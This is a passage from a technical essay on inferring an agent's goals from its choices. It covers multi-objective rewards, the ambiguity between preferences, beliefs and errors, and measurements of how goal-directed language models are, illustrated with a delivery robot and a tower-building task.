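| (7, 7) over (2, 10) | $7 > 10 - 8w$ | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| (8, 5) over (5, 9) | $5 + 3w > 9 - 4w$ | 0.571 to 0.625 |

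The first two rows could come from a single trip with all three routes open. The last row needs a trip with two other routes open. To narrow the range further, the observer could offer a choice between (7, 4) and (5, 7), which are equally good at $w = 0.6$. Each well-chosen pair halves the range, so ten more would leave it about 0.00005 wide.

An observer learns much less from watching the robot than from asking it to compare routes. If all three routes are open every day, the robot always takes the side streets, and a year of such trips supports only the first two rows of the table. Asking the robot whether it prefers the road to the park, or closing the side streets for a day, would show whether $w$ is above or below 0.5.

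With a robot that sometimes picks the worse route, the observer can estimate $w$ from how often it makes each choice. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that a person who compares two options has hidden weights and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta (u_1 - u_2)}}$$

The number $\eta$ measures how consistent the answers are. Suppose the robot answers in this way and prefers (8, 5) to (5, 9) on 55% of occasions, and (7, 7) to (10, 2) also on 55%. Odds of 55 to 45 have a logarithm of about 0.2, so

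$$3\eta w - 4\eta(1 - w) = 0.2, \qquad -3\eta w + 5\eta(1 - w) = 0.2$$

Adding the equations gives $\eta(1 - w) = 0.4$, which then gives $\eta w = 0.6$, so $w = 0.6$ and $\eta = 1$. If the first figure had been 57%, the estimate of $w$ would have risen only to about 0.604, but the estimate of $\eta$ would have risen to 1.22.

Cherukuri and Lala claim that the number of comparisons needed to find the weights grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The options compared must also differ in enough ways to tell the weights apart.

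### A choice that no weights explain

Now suppose that roadworks reduce the score of the side streets to (5, 5), and the robot still takes them. No weighted sum fits this choice, because $w$ would have to be below 0.375 for the robot to prefer the side streets to the road, and above 0.625 for it to prefer them to the park. The road and the park average (6, 6), so at least one of them has a weighted sum of 6 or more whatever the weights are, while the side streets always have a weighted sum of 5.

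The side streets are still on the Pareto front, because neither of the other routes dominates them. But they now lie in a dent in the front, and a weighted sum never selects an option inside a dent, whatever the weights.

The choice does fit a robot that maximises its worst score, since the worst score is 5 for the side streets and 2 for each of the other routes. Such a robot would also have made the first two choices in the table. In the third, both routes have a worst score of 5, so it could have picked either. The range of 0.571 to 0.625 therefore depended on the assumption that the robot uses a weighted sum, which nothing in the table tested. The two kinds of robot would choose differently once the roadworks start, because one that uses a weighted sum with $w = 0.6$ would switch to the main road.

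Other explanations also fit the choice of (5, 5). The robot may care about a third objective, such as noise. If it compared the side streets with the road on one day and with the park on another, its weights may have changed in between. Or it may multiply the two scores, which gives 25 for the side streets and 20 for each of the others. Multiplying the scores ranks the routes in the same order as adding their logarithms with equal weights, so whether a weighted sum fits can depend on the scale the observer uses. Offering a route that scores (4, 10) would distinguish a robot that multiplies its scores from one that maximises its worst score. The robot that multiplies would take the new route, because its product is 40, and the other would stay on the side streets.

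The robot's choice also depends on whether it optimises its scores on each trip or its average scores over many trips. If it tosses a coin every morning to choose between the road and the park, it averages 6 on both objectives. A robot that maximises the lower of its two average scores would do this and never use the side streets.

### Goals that no single reward expresses

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a task as a ranking of all the policies an agent could follow. It examines when a single reward function gives the same ranking as several objectives and a rule for combining them. The reward function must be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. The paper proves that such a reward function exists only if the rule ranks policies in the same way as a weighted sum of the objectives.

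The robot's daily choice between the road and the park shows why no single reward can reproduce the worst-average rule's ranking. Always taking the road has a worst average of 2, and so does always taking the park, while tossing a coin has a worst average of 6. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both fixed policies. Under any single reward, the coin toss earns the average of what the two fixed policies earn, so it can't earn more than both.

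Skalse and Abate prove the same for several other rules:

- Put safety first and use speed only to break ties.
- Count how many objectives reach a set threshold.
- Maximise one objective while keeping another above a minimum, as when the robot has to avoid the road as much as possible but average eight minutes or less.

The exceptions are cases in which the rule hardly matters. For example, a robot that maximises its lowest average score is simply maximising safety if safety always scores lowest. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if two gambles are equally good for a group whenever they are equally good for every member, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In the newer theorem, objectives take the place of members.

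The theorem keeps the set of states fixed. Skalse and Abate note that an agent trying to raise its lowest score may need to consider the reward it has already collected. For example, a robot that took the road yesterday may take the park today. If the state included the month's running total for each objective, an engineer could give the robot a reward equal to the lower total on the last day, and this single reward would make it balance the two objectives.

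An observer may still not notice when a single reward is the wrong description. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is just one policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward will make it optimal. For instance, the observer could assign one point to whatever the agent does in each state and nothing to anything else. For the robot that keeps taking the (5, 5) route, this reward is a point for using the side streets. It fits every trip, although it has nothing to do with speed or safety. To rule out a single reward, the observer needs to know how the agent ranks policies it doesn't follow, such as whether it would prefer the coin toss to always taking the road and to always taking the park. Most methods of learning rewards assume a single Markovian reward from the start, and Skalse and Abate warn that this assumption will often be false.

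### Explaining any choices with enough rankings

Economists have studied a version of the problem in which the observer has no scores and knows only which option someone picks from every possible menu. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains such picks with several rankings, each of which may govern different menus. In one example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking can put chicken above steak on one menu and below it on the other. Two rankings can explain the picks, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner might have a good reason to switch, because a restaurant that serves frog's legs may also know how to cook a steak.

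Kalai and colleagues prove that with $N$ options, $N - 1$ rankings are enough to explain any picks. Their proof starts with an option $b$ that the person does not pick from the full menu. For each other option, it uses a ranking that puts that option first and $b$ second. If the person picks something other than $b$, the ranking with that option at the top explains the pick. If the person picks $b$, the menu must be missing some other option. The ranking with the missing option at the top then explains the pick, because $b$ is the highest-ranked option available.

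With three routes, there are 24 ways to pick one route from each menu of two or three. A single ranking can explain only 6 of them, but two rankings can explain all 24. As the number of routes, $N$, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than $N - 1$ rankings tends to zero. With many routes, a robot that picked one at random for each menu and then always repeated that pick would almost certainly appear to have nearly as many goals as there were routes. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

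The smallest number of rankings may still differ from the number of objectives that someone wrote into the agent. Compare two rules for the delivery robot:

1. Take the safest route, unless it takes more than an hour, in which case take the fastest.
2. Take the safest route, unless its safety score is 8 or less, in which case take the fastest.

Under the first rule, the robot prefers the ten-minute park route to the six-minute road. If the city then opens a canal path that is even safer but takes 70 minutes, the robot switches to the road, although the park route is still open. Explaining both choices takes two rankings of the routes. The second rule uses the same two objectives but needs only one ranking, which lists the routes with a safety score above 8 in order of safety and then the rest in order of speed.

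The count can also be far too high. Kalai and colleagues consider a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine. Explaining this for a list of 100 wines takes seven rankings, even though the diner may just want a cheap wine and suspect that the cheapest is undrinkable. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale would need more than 40 rankings for a field of 100. Kalai and colleagues suggest it would be better to explain this voter as balancing two opposed considerations every time. Their method can't express this, because it applies only one ranking to each menu. It is therefore better suited to what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise than to an agent that balances its objectives differently depending on the menu. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the method ignores context, such as what the options are and why someone might want them.

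### When the objectives are also unknown

Weighted sums are more restrictive than collections of rankings, but they are also ambiguous if the observer doesn't know what the objectives are. Suppose one robot gives speed a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.4. Another gives speed a weight of 0.2 and "all-round quality", the average of the speed and safety scores, a weight of 0.8. Both robots give every option the same total score, so the observer can't tell from their choices which objectives each one has.

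| Route | First robot: 0.6 speed + 0.4 safety | Second robot: 0.8 quality + 0.2 speed |
|---|---|---|
| Road (10, 2) | 6.0 + 0.8 = 6.8 | 4.8 + 2.0 = 6.8 |
| Side streets (7, 7) | 4.2 + 2.8 = 7.0 | 5.6 + 1.4 = 7.0 |
| Park (2, 10) | 1.2 + 4.0 = 5.2 | 4.8 + 0.4 = 5.2 |

The totals agree for every possible route, so the robots make the same choices and would give the same answers if asked to compare any routes. They would choose differently if someone removed speed from their objectives. The first robot would then choose only by safety and take the park. The second would choose only by quality and take the side streets, which score 7 on quality against 6 for each of the other routes.

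In general, if $\mathbf{V}$ is the list of an option's scores, $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, and $A$ is any invertible matrix, then

$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{V} = \big(A^{-\top}\mathbf{w}\big)^\top \big(A\mathbf{V}\big)$$

The right-hand side has new objectives $A\mathbf{V}$ and new weights, but gives the same total. The observer can't even tell how many objectives there are, because the total could be the only objective. Similarly, an air conditioner and a heater can look like one thermostat.

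Cherukuri and Lala set out to recover hidden objectives from comparisons, but their proof sketch uses a regression on the differences between the options' scores, so the observer must already know those scores. The result therefore shows only how to find the weights of known objectives.

An observer can learn more by watching the agent under different weights. Suppose the operator of the first robot tells it to be more careful, and it changes its weights to 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety. One fixed objective could not explain its choices both before and after the change, so the observer would know it has at least two. Speed and quality could still explain all the choices, but only if quality now had a weight of 1.4 and speed a weight of −0.4. An observer who knew that the robot never gives speed a negative weight could rule this out.

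### Options that the agent cannot rank

All of these methods assume that the agent can rank any two options or judge them equally good, an assumption economists call *completeness*. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reports his argument that forcing people to decide when they cannot choose violates their rationality. Later work represented incomplete preferences by several utilities, with a clear preference only when all of them give the same ranking. One of the robot's routes is then clearly better than another only if it dominates it.

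Drago and colleagues want to learn objectives from a human expert who compares pairs of trajectories (recorded runs). The expert can say that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are *incomparable*. Other methods usually treat pairs the expert can't decide between as mistakes and discard them. Drago and colleagues keep them because the expert's indecision may show that the objectives conflict.

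The difference between "equally good" and "incomparable" appears when one option improves slightly. Suppose someone can't choose between a route scoring (8, 5) and one scoring (5, 9). If the two are equally good, raising the first to (8.1, 5) should make the person prefer it. If they are incomparable, the person will probably still be undecided. Drago and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted more. In another study, people who were allowed to defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. A log of the delivery robot's trips couldn't contain deferred choices, because the robot has to take some route every day even if it can't rank the routes.

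To turn the answers into objectives, Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$ be the differences between the two options on each of $d$ objectives, and let $\bar\delta$ be their average. Each answer gets a score $h$, and its probability is proportional to $e^h$:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma \sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$$

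The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the expert calls options equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive the expert is to conflict. For (8, 5) against (5, 9), the differences are 3 and −4. With the constants that Drago and colleagues use in their own example ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 0.5$), the probabilities are:

| Answer | (8, 5) against (5, 9) | Two identical routes |
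|---|---|---|
| First is better | 4% | 17% |
| Second is better | 10% | 17% |
| Equally good | 16% | 48% |
| Incomparable | 70% | 17% |

Cherukuri and Lala's model allows only the first two answers. It would give 50% to each of them in both columns at $w = 0.571$, so the answers wouldn't show whether the expert was undecided between two very different routes or looking at the same route twice. Their model may still better describe an agent that adds up weighted scores, since such an agent can always rank two options.

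### What the fourth answer can and cannot reveal

Drago and colleagues assume that the number of objectives is known, which they think is reasonable because an engineer decides what the expert should judge. Someone trying to discover an unfamiliar agent's goals wouldn't know the number. Finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of comparisons is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

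Fitting the model is difficult too. The usual approach is to minimise a *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the answers. This is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because a search that can only go downhill will then end up at the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model has a loss that is convex in the differences between the options. By "reasonable" they mean that the most likely answer should be:

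- a clear preference, when one option is vastly better on everything
- "equally good", when the options hardly differ
- "incomparable", when each option is vastly better on something

The loss for the answer "incomparable" cannot be convex, so a search may get stuck at a point that isn't the best. Along a line of comparisons that runs from a huge conflict between speed and safety, through two identical options, to a huge conflict the other way, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers at both ends. Its probability there is therefore more than a quarter, and its loss levels off instead of growing without limit. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat throughout, which would make "incomparable" just as likely for identical options. Drago and colleagues show that this is impossible given the other requirements. For two objectives, they give a method that finds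 the best fit whenever there is one, but they leave the problem open for three or more.

Even with unlimited answers and the best fit, an observer could not fully recover the objectives. Drago and colleagues' main theorem on this assumes that the expert follows their model, that each objective is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons are varied enough. Under these assumptions, the answers determine the sum of the objectives exactly, but determine the conflict between them only up to an unknown scale, because a large conflict with a small $\gamma$ gives the same answers as a small conflict with a large $\gamma$. For example, suppose one route is three points better than another on speed and one point worse on safety. If $\gamma$ were twice as large, the same answers would fit a route that was two points better on speed and equally safe, so the fitted objectives may show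 no conflict where the expert sees one.

The remaining ambiguity depends on the number of objectives. With two, the ambiguity is which objective is which, and the observer can resolve it by judging which one resembles speed. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the choices equally well. The model uses only the sum of the differences and their spread around the average, and rotating the objectives about the direction in which they all increase equally changes neither. Suppose one route is three points better than another on speed and equal on safety and quietness, so that the differences are (3, 0, 0). One such rotation changes them to (2, −1, 2). The sum is still 3 and the squared distances from the average still add up to 6, so the model gives every answer the same probability as before. But the route that dominated the other under the original objectives is less safe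 than it under the rotated ones.

This example also shows a weakness in the model, which measures how much the differences vary rather than whether some are positive and others negative. Drago and colleagues want a clear preference to be more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option dominates. They show that with four or more objectives, no value of $\gamma$ meets both this requirement and their others.

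They illustrate the theorem with an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. One objective rewards it for reaching a target in the bottom right corner, another rewards it for being near the top, and a third penalises it for being next to an obstacle. A simulated expert answered 5,000 comparisons in each of ten runs, and the researchers set $\gamma$ to its true value so that only the rotation was in doubt. With the first two objectives, they recovered the target almost exactly, along with the gradual decline in reward from the top row to the bottom. With all three, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two recovered objectives, and the objective for being near the top also rewarded the agent for reaching the target. The expert's answers came from the same model that the researchers fitted, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people answer in this way.

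An engineer may still be able to use objectives that are only partly right. Policies that are best for the sum of the learned objectives are also best for the sum of the true ones. Unequal weightings of the learned objectives, however, correspond to different weightings of the true ones. Suppose there are two objectives and the learned conflict between them is half its true size. If the engineer gives speed a weight of 0.8, they will get the robot that a weight of 0.65 would have produced with the true objectives. Even a weight of 1 would have the effect that 0.75 should have, so the engineer could never get a robot that optimises only speed.

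## Can goals be told apart from beliefs, ability and mistakes?

Inferring rewards or weights from choices requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's goal produces its actions. In the usual models, the agent always picks its best option, or picks better options more often according to a known formula. Real agents also make systematic mistakes, hold false beliefs and lack abilities. If the delivery robot goes through the park when the road is safe and four minutes quicker, it may care about safety more than we thought, wrongly believe that the road is icy, or have failed to work out that the road is open.

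### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without a behavioural model. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. The observer has to work backwards from the policy to the pair that produced it:

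$$\pi = p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

Take a robot that always chooses the quicker of two routes, when the road takes six minutes and the park takes ten:

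| Explanation | Reward for the road | Reward for the park | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants speed | −6 | −10 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, wants delay | 6 | 10 | Takes the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Has a fixed habit of taking the quicker route |

All three explanations predict that the robot will take the road. If roadworks double the road's travel time to twelve minutes, all three predict that it will switch to the park. Observing the robot in new environments often helps when the observer knows the planner and is unsure only of the reward, but it doesn't help here because the three explanations make the same prediction in every possible environment.

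For the same reason, someone who only wants to predict the robot can use any row of the table. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such cases to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so that no data can change their relative probability. But the choice of row matters to someone who wants to help the robot achieve its goals, because a helper who believed the middle row would send it by the slowest route. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function.

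### Does simplicity pick the right explanation?

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the policy can be used to generate it, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
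2. A few more symbols turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair is the fixed habit with a reward of zero. Another is an agent that gets a point for each action the policy prescribes and never looks ahead.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so describing the robot as aiming for delay is about as simple as describing it as aiming for speed. In a talk on the theorem, Armstrong noted that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to imply that people are fully rational and always make the best available decision.

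Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the strength of this bias for each person and each product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating people's preferences from their errors.

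This evidence shows that a sensible description of a person is complex, but the person's policy is complex too, since it includes all those biased choices. The sensible pair might still be the shortest way to generate the policy. This is quite plausible for the robot, because the shortest program for its policy probably estimates how long each route will take and picks the route with the lowest estimate. The "habit" in the bottom row would then be the same program with a reward of zero attached, and anyone who read the program would find a search for the quickest route.

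Even so, simplicity would favour the sensible pair only slightly. A common way of turning simplicity into probability is to halve a program's initial probability for each extra bit. If the habit took three more bits, the odds against it would be eight to one, and they would stay there however long the observer watched. Armstrong and Mindermann found that using measures of complexity that count a program's running time doesn't remove the problem either.

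Defining a goal as what an agent's behaviour is directed at resolves the case of the anti-rational robot. Planning software often minimises a penalty instead of maximising a reward. Software that lists each route's minutes as positive numbers and picks the lowest matches the middle row exactly, but nobody would say that the robot wants to be late. By this definition, its goal is speed, whichever sign the software uses. The definition doesn't resolve the case of an agent that only sometimes goes wrong. A robot that takes the quickest route except on Mondays may have an odd preference about Mondays or a fault in its calendar.

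### Adding assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that observers can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share some of these assumptions.

One way to add such assumptions is to build a known bias into the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work that did this for risk aversion and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an agent is most impatient about rewards that are close at hand. Suppose an agent values a reward of $r$ points after $d$ days at $r/(1+d)$. On Monday it can plan to collect either 10 points on Tuesday or 16 on Wednesday. These are worth 5 and 5.33, so it plans to wait for the 16. On Tuesday they are worth 10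 and 8, so it takes the 10 instead.

No fixed discount factor $\gamma$ explains both decisions, because the plan requires $16\gamma > 10$ and the action requires $16\gamma < 10$. An observer who assumes a fixed discount factor must conclude that the agent's rewards changed overnight. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can conclude that the rewards stayed the same and the agent gave in to temptation. The two choices don't show which observer is right.

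Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and his co-workers tried this in 2019, learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties. This approach may suit AI agents better than people, because an engineer can give an agent many tasks with known goals and record its characteristic errors. The observer would then have to assume that the agent makes the same errors when it pursues a goal nobody assigned.

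No behavioural model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate note that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to faulty conclusions about the reward. For three standard models, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far the agent's policy may depart from the model. One model assumes that the agent always acts optimally, and the other two assume different kinds of noisy choice. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong behavioural model sometimes caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

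A small error in an observer's model can noticeably distort the preference it infers. Suppose the observer assumes logistic choice, in which the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward divided by the amount of noise. If a robot takes the road on 99% of trips and the park on the rest, the observer estimates this ratio as $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. But if a faulty sensor caused nine out of every ten park trips, the robot would have taken the road on about 99.9% of trips without the fault, and the true ratio would be about 6.9. The observer has underestimated the robot's preference by a third, although the fault affected fewer than 1% of trips. If the robot had taken each route about half the time, a fault affecting the same share of all trips would have shifted the estimate by only about 0.04.

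An observer's mistakes about the agent's options can be worse. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic for the inference. For example, if the road was closed all month and the observer didn't know, the log would make the robot seem to strongly dislike roads.

### Trading beliefs against values

An agent with false beliefs can also look like an agent with unusual values. Suppose a robot loses one point for each minute of travel, and will accept a detour of up to eight minutes to avoid a bridge that may be icy. It must expect crossing the bridge to cost eight points more than the detour would, apart from the time. But two very different robots would expect this:

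$$0.8 \times 10 = 0.2 \times 40 = 8$$

One robot believes there is an 80% chance of ice and would lose 10 points if it hit any, while another believes the chance is 20% but would lose 40 points. Both have an expected loss of 8 points, so they will take the same detours as long as their beliefs stay the same.

To tell them apart, the observer has to change what the robots believe by a known amount. If a reliable sensor reports that there is definitely ice, one robot will accept a detour of 10 minutes and the other a detour of 40. A weaker signal also helps, such as a warning light that is twice as likely to come on when there is ice as when there isn't. By the rules of probability, the light should raise one robot's estimate of the chance of ice from 80% to 89% and the other's from 20% to 33%, which changes their limits to 8.9 and 13.3 minutes. The observer has to assume that both robots trust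 the light and update correctly, because if they ignored it, both would still turn back at eight minutes.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the same action fits opposite goals, depending on the agent's beliefs. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the winning pair. Her reward in one case is the negative of her reward in the other, and she is rational in both.

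If someone told Alice which cards Bob held, her next decision would reveal which goal she had. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining the algorithm she uses to decide. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, that would indicate that she wants money. They warn that this works only if the parts of the algorithm mean what their names suggest, since a variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else.

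### Noise or a second goal

Observers often put down anything they can't explain to noise, and in doing so they can miss a goal. Suppose the delivery robot takes the road on 70% of days and the park on 30%. Under the logistic model, an observer would infer a mild preference for the road:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = 0.7, \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Here $\Delta$ is the scaled reward difference. But the robot may instead follow a rule of keeping off the road when children are nearby, which happens on 30% of days. In that case its choices contain no noise. If the log doesn't include whether children were nearby, this robot and the noisy one have the same record.

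The explanations lead to different predictions about a more capable version of the robot. If the park trips are errors, it should make fewer of them and take the road nearly every day, but if the robot is protecting children, it would still go through the park on those days.

Recording where the children were would settle the matter, since the robot with the rule would then be perfectly predictable. The observer could also change the travel times. Suppose the noisy robot cares only about time, so that the road's four-minute advantage accounts for the whole 0.85:

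| Time by road (park takes 10 minutes) | Noisy robot takes the road | Robot with the rule takes the road |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| 8 minutes | 60% | 70% |
| 12 minutes | 40% | 0% |

This test works because the robot with the rule never trades travel time against danger to children. A robot that weighed the two against each other would be harder to detect. Suppose the danger on the road varies from day to day, the log doesn't record it, and the robot takes the road whenever the time saved outweighs the danger. If the danger follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, this robot will take the road exactly as often as the noisy robot at every travel time. Varying the travel times would then never reveal that the robot cared about danger, because its responses to danger would look like noise.

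### When only the beliefs are unknown

The robots on the icy bridge differ in both beliefs and values. Bellot and colleagues fix the values and ask how much uncertainty remains. Their agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and the observer can see the utility that each decision produces. They also assume that the agent is **grounded**, meaning that its model gives the right probability of every outcome of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it:

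$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

An agent is grounded if its beliefs $\hat P$ about all the variables $V$ in the model match the true probabilities $P$ in its original environment. An agent that has learned by trying each decision many times might come close to this. An observer can predict what a grounded agent will do in that environment by calculating which decision is best there. But the agent's beliefs about a changed environment may still be wrong, or at least unknown to the observer.

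The medical AI example shows why. The AI has two treatments, A and B, and its new patients all take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to the same level. Of its present patients, 40% already have that blood pressure, and among them A works for half and B works for all. The existing records don't show what would happen to the other 60% if the drug changed their blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues define the AI's *preference gap* as the expected success of one treatment minus that of the other, according to the AI's own model. The smallest possible gap in favour of B comes from a model in which, for the unknown 60%, B always fails and A always works. The smallest gap in favour of A comes from the opposite model:

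$$\min \Delta_{B > A} = 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$$

$$\min \Delta_{A > B} = 0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8$$

Both figures are negative, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI prefers. The observer has still learned something from the records, because without data both figures would have been −1.

An observer can rule out a treatment only if another one is better in every model that fits the data. Suppose the treatments don't affect blood pressure, a share $q$ of the present patients already have the new level, and A and B succeed for shares $a$ and $b$ of them. B is certain to succeed for at least $qb$ of the new group, while A could succeed for as many as $qa + 1 - q$. The AI is therefore certain to reject A exactly when

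$$q(b - a) > 1 - q$$

In the example, $b - a$ is 0.5, so the observer could rule out A if more than two-thirds of the present patients had the new level of blood pressure. Even if B always worked and A never did, more than half of them would need to have it. This requirement is demanding enough to suggest that behaviour alone will seldom rule out a decision when the new environment makes a rare condition universal.

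Data from several environments can make the AI's decisions easier to predict. For example, if the new environment will fix both the patients' blood pressure and their diet, records from a trial that fixed only their diet may help. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. Partial information helps, but it may not be enough to settle which decision the AI will make. If the AI learns that 90% of a group of older patients have the relevant blood pressure, but not why, Bellot and colleagues' lower bounds on the gap for patients at that level are −0.55 in favour of B and −1 in favour of A.

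An observer cannot infer some beliefs from behaviour, however much of it they see. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, such as another sex or race. They show that any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing this, so an observer can never establish that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair in this sense.

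All these limits come from beliefs alone, since the observer sees the utility and knows that the AI maximises it. Relaxing the assumptions makes the limits wider:

| Assumption about the medical AI | Smallest gap in favour of B | Smallest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, with a known utility | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs may be slightly wrong (total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
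| It pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, with no known relation to the measured one | −1 | −1 |

This uncertainty is a more serious problem for prediction than the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Their explanations of a policy all predict the same actions, but two grounded AIs with the same goal can choose different treatments once the second drug arrives. An observer who expected B and saw the AI prescribe A might well conclude that its goal had changed.

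### Ability and the use of it

An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore gives its agent standard capability tests before changing the environment to study its goals. It finds that the agent behaves much the same after changes that leave the task equally difficult, but differently when the task is harder or when the environment contains irrelevant objects that resemble goals.

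Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn this precaution into a measurement. They first estimate what a model is able to do, and then how much of that ability it uses on a larger task:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

$R_\pi$ is the model's score on the larger task and $R_{\pi_0}$ is the score from acting at random. The maximum is the best average score an agent with the model's ability $c$ can get. A model that uses all its ability gets 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance gets 0.

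In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately asked the model to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it judged tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated agent's towers average 17.2 and the model's own average 16.1. The model's towers are 1.1 centimetres taller than random ones, when its measuring ability would have allowed 2.2, so its goal-directedness is $1.1/2.2 = 0.5$.

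They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Besides building the tall tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build those towers despite random interference, all without knowing the heights in advance. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the measuring tasks was too small to be certain.

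Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and built a poor pair of towers without doing so. The length of the conversation did not explain the decline. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Scoring only the final towers would not have revealed this difference between the models' abilities and their use of them.

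The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but it still performed well below its ability even when encouraged.

The method depends on the small task revealing the model's full ability. If a model is also careless when it estimates a single block, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The model must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood this, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best.

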